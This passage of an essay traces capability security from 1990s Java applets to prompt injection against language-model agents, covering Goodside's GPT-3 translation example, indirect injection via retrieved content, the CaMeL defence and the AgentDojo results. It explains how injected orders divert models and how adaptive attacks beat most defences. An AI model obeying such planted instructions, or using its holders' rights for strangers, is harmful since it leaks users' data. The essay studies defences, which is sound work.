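If a lack of deployed agents kept capability security out of AI safety, one would expect people to have adopted capability security wherever untrusted programs did run. The web of the 1990s is a test of this. W3C, which sets web standards, used the term "mobile code" for programs that travel across a network and run on the computer at the other end. A web page could include an applet, a small Java program that ran on the visitor's machine. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues (1997) remarked in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* that users often didn't know the applet was there.

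Java at first barred every applet from the user's files and let it make network connections only to the computer it came from. These restrictions stopped applets from stealing files, but they also prevented anyone from writing a word processor as an applet. Java placed no restrictions on programs already on the user's disk. Electric Communities' *The E Extensions to Java* objected that a user who wanted to grant an applet some power had to grant it all powers.

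Electric Communities, a Silicon Valley company, wanted to build online places for entertainment and commerce, where strangers' programs would have to work together. It developed an early form of E, the language that Miller coordinated, and advertised it in a short overview, *E Programming Language* (1996). In one example, an untrusted program should be able to add a limited number of records to a database and do nothing else, so the programmer writes a small trusted object that can only add those records and gives the program a reference to it. In the same period, Rees's *A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus* described Scheme 48, a programming environment he had designed around the security principles of operating systems.

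Speed was a good reason to build protection into a programming language. Wallach and colleagues measured two sets of Java programs and found that they crossed the boundary between more and less trusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time. By their rough estimate, each crossing took 230 microseconds when hardware kept the two sides apart and 0.2 microseconds when software did. Thirty thousand crossings would therefore take about 7 seconds with hardware protection and 6 milliseconds with software.

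Wallach and colleagues compared capabilities with two other remedies and thought Java was an ideal environment for capabilities. Its standard libraries were an obstacle, because they let a program open files directly, and changing this would have affected all the code that relied on them. Netscape and Microsoft chose a different method for their browsers, though some marketing material called it "capability-based security". When a program tries to do something sensitive, the browser looks back through the chain of procedure calls that led to the attempt. It refuses if it reaches code that lacks the necessary right before it reaches code that has switched that right on.

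Capability designs appeared quickly once untrusted programs were running on millions of machines, but the largest companies did not adopt them, as one would expect given the weak incentives to make software secure. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Electric Communities had a product to sell and a thirty-year tradition to draw on, while AI safety researchers had no product that strangers might attack.

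### Prompt injection and tool-using agents

AI began to reach a similar position in September 2022. Riley Goodside showed that orders in the text GPT-3 was working on could divert the OpenAI language model from its task. When he asked it to translate a sentence into French, and the sentence contained an order to ignore the request, GPT-3 followed the order. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The AI Incident Database lists reports from the same month of pranksters using it to make a GPT-3 bot on Twitter post rude messages. The bot could only post messages, so the attack probably couldn't have done much more harm than that.

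Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to defeat several well-known attacks on websites but had no reliable way to defeat this one. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the data as a command. If the model also holds the user's rights, it becomes a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler, because it can use those rights to follow instructions from a stranger's web page.

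*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) showed that an attacker can attack a model without talking to it, by planting instructions in material the model is likely to retrieve. The paper demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat service and on code-completion tools.

From 2023, developers connected language models to more and more tools. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains, once a model has credentials or some other means of acting, an injected instruction can leak data or make unauthorized changes. In 2026, AI companies also reported cases of their agents breaking into real computer systems.

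*AgentDojo* (2024) soon gave researchers a standard way to test defences, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *AgentArmor* (2025), the tasks include handling email, booking travel and online banking. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) then proposed a guiding rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so it recommends building agents that can do less.

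*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, described an explicit capability design called CaMeL in the same year. According to *AgentArmor*, CaMeL writes code to carry out the user's request and controls how information flows through that code. Suppose the engineer asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's web page and mail the summary to the contractor, and the page contains an order to send her drawings to a rival firm. With suitable rules, CaMeL can use the page's contents in the summary without letting any of them determine who receives mail or which files go out. The problem of controlling where data may travel is close to Lampson's confinement problem.

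*AutoDojo* (2026) reports an independent test of CaMeL and other defences on five language models:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks against CaMeL | Below 10 per cent |
| Overall protection | CaMeL was the most effective defence |
| Usefulness when nobody attacks | CaMeL lost the most on four of the five models |
| Usefulness lost by Progent, which writes an access policy for each task | Up to 7 percentage points |

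Fixed attacks are an easy test because real attackers adapt. When *AutoDojo* generated attacks adapted to the defences, most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attacks failed against some of the adapted ones. CaMeL has an advantage against adapted attacks because rewording an instruction doesn't change where it came from. But that advantage depends on someone having specified the rules correctly, which was also the problem with the assistant's access list.

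These figures depend on the benchmark's quality. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill it is supposed to pay. The agent then can't complete the task under any defence, which makes defences look less useful under attack than they are. The flaw doesn't affect measurements taken without an attack, so it can't explain CaMeL's loss of usefulness in those.

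Researchers returned to older ideas from capability security once there were agents to apply them to. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the confused deputy problem to the tools an agent can see, which it treats as the agent's standing authority. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions combine when a company uses several agents. If one agent can read drawings and another can mail strangers, together they may leak the drawings, even though neither could alone. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority was meant for cases like this.

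### Other reasons for the new interest

AI risk writers hardly used capability security for several decades, but CaMeL appeared only about two and a half years after prompt injection was named. This is the order one would expect if researchers had been waiting for something to secure, though other things changed at the same time.

Commercial pressure could be one of the ways deployment led to more research on access control, so I don't think it is a rival explanation. Companies had a reason to pay for this work only because they were selling agents, and a customer whose assistant gives away her files may stop paying. Research on language models of every kind also grew enormously, so a larger number of papers about access control doesn't prove that the topic gets a larger share of researchers' attention.

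A more serious difficulty is that most of this work concerns a person who tricks the AI, whereas AI risk writers worried that the AI itself would be the attacker. The same restrictions can help in both cases, since an assistant that can't write to the rival firm can't do so whether it has been tricked or is acting on its own initiative. But someone can adopt them against prompt injection without having any opinion about treacherous AI, so the new research provides little evidence about whether the older worry had become easier to address.

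Three of the six researchers behind *Not what you've signed up for* were at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, and Willison described himself as a "security-minded engineer", so at the start it was security people who found a new kind of program to protect. This supports the explanation less than a change of mind among alignment researchers would have. Some safety research also kept its earlier form after agents arrived. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* moves the gridworld problems into settings such as a database migration, but the agent still has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous, and nobody limits its access in advance. One paper can't show how common this approach is.

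None of these agents was a superintelligence. Someone who believed that a superintelligence would escape any restriction could accept everything that happened after 2022 and say that weaker systems had always been a separate matter. The timing is therefore evidence against the idea that access control is useless for AI in general, but it doesn't show whether people neglected access control because they had no agents to secure, because they expected the period of weak agents to be too short to matter, or for both reasons.

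### Whether researchers could have prepared

One objection is that AI safety researchers could have studied an agent's access before any agents were deployed, because they were used to preparing for things that didn't exist. They worked for years on the goals of a hypothetical superintelligence, and Leike and colleagues said they had chosen their problems with very powerful agents in mind.

The objection is right as far as general principles go. A program that reads strangers' text shouldn't be free to act on that text with its owner's rights, and anyone who had read Hardy's paper could have said so in 1990. Capsicum and seL4 were available long before anyone had an AI assistant to run on them. Babcock and colleagues showed in 2016 that useful preparation was possible, and more of it would have taken little effort.

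Testing defences would have been much harder. A defence has to stop attacks without preventing the agent from doing its job, so to test one, researchers need an agent that can do the job. In 2017, someone could have built a simulated office like AgentDojo's, but no agent of the time could have worked in it. Leike and colleagues used two algorithms to train agents for a million steps to cross a bridge over a lake of lava on a small grid. When they moved the bridge by one square, the algorithms scored −72.5 and −78.5 on average, and the agents ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall. Such an agent would have failed at answering mail with or without access control, so no defence would have appeared to reduce its performance.

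Researchers would also have had to guess what kind of program an agent would be. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) concentrated on systems that learn from rewards or labelled examples, which was a reasonable guess. It discussed at length how such a system might need protection from tampering with its reward, but researchers then had little reason to protect it from malicious instructions on a web page.
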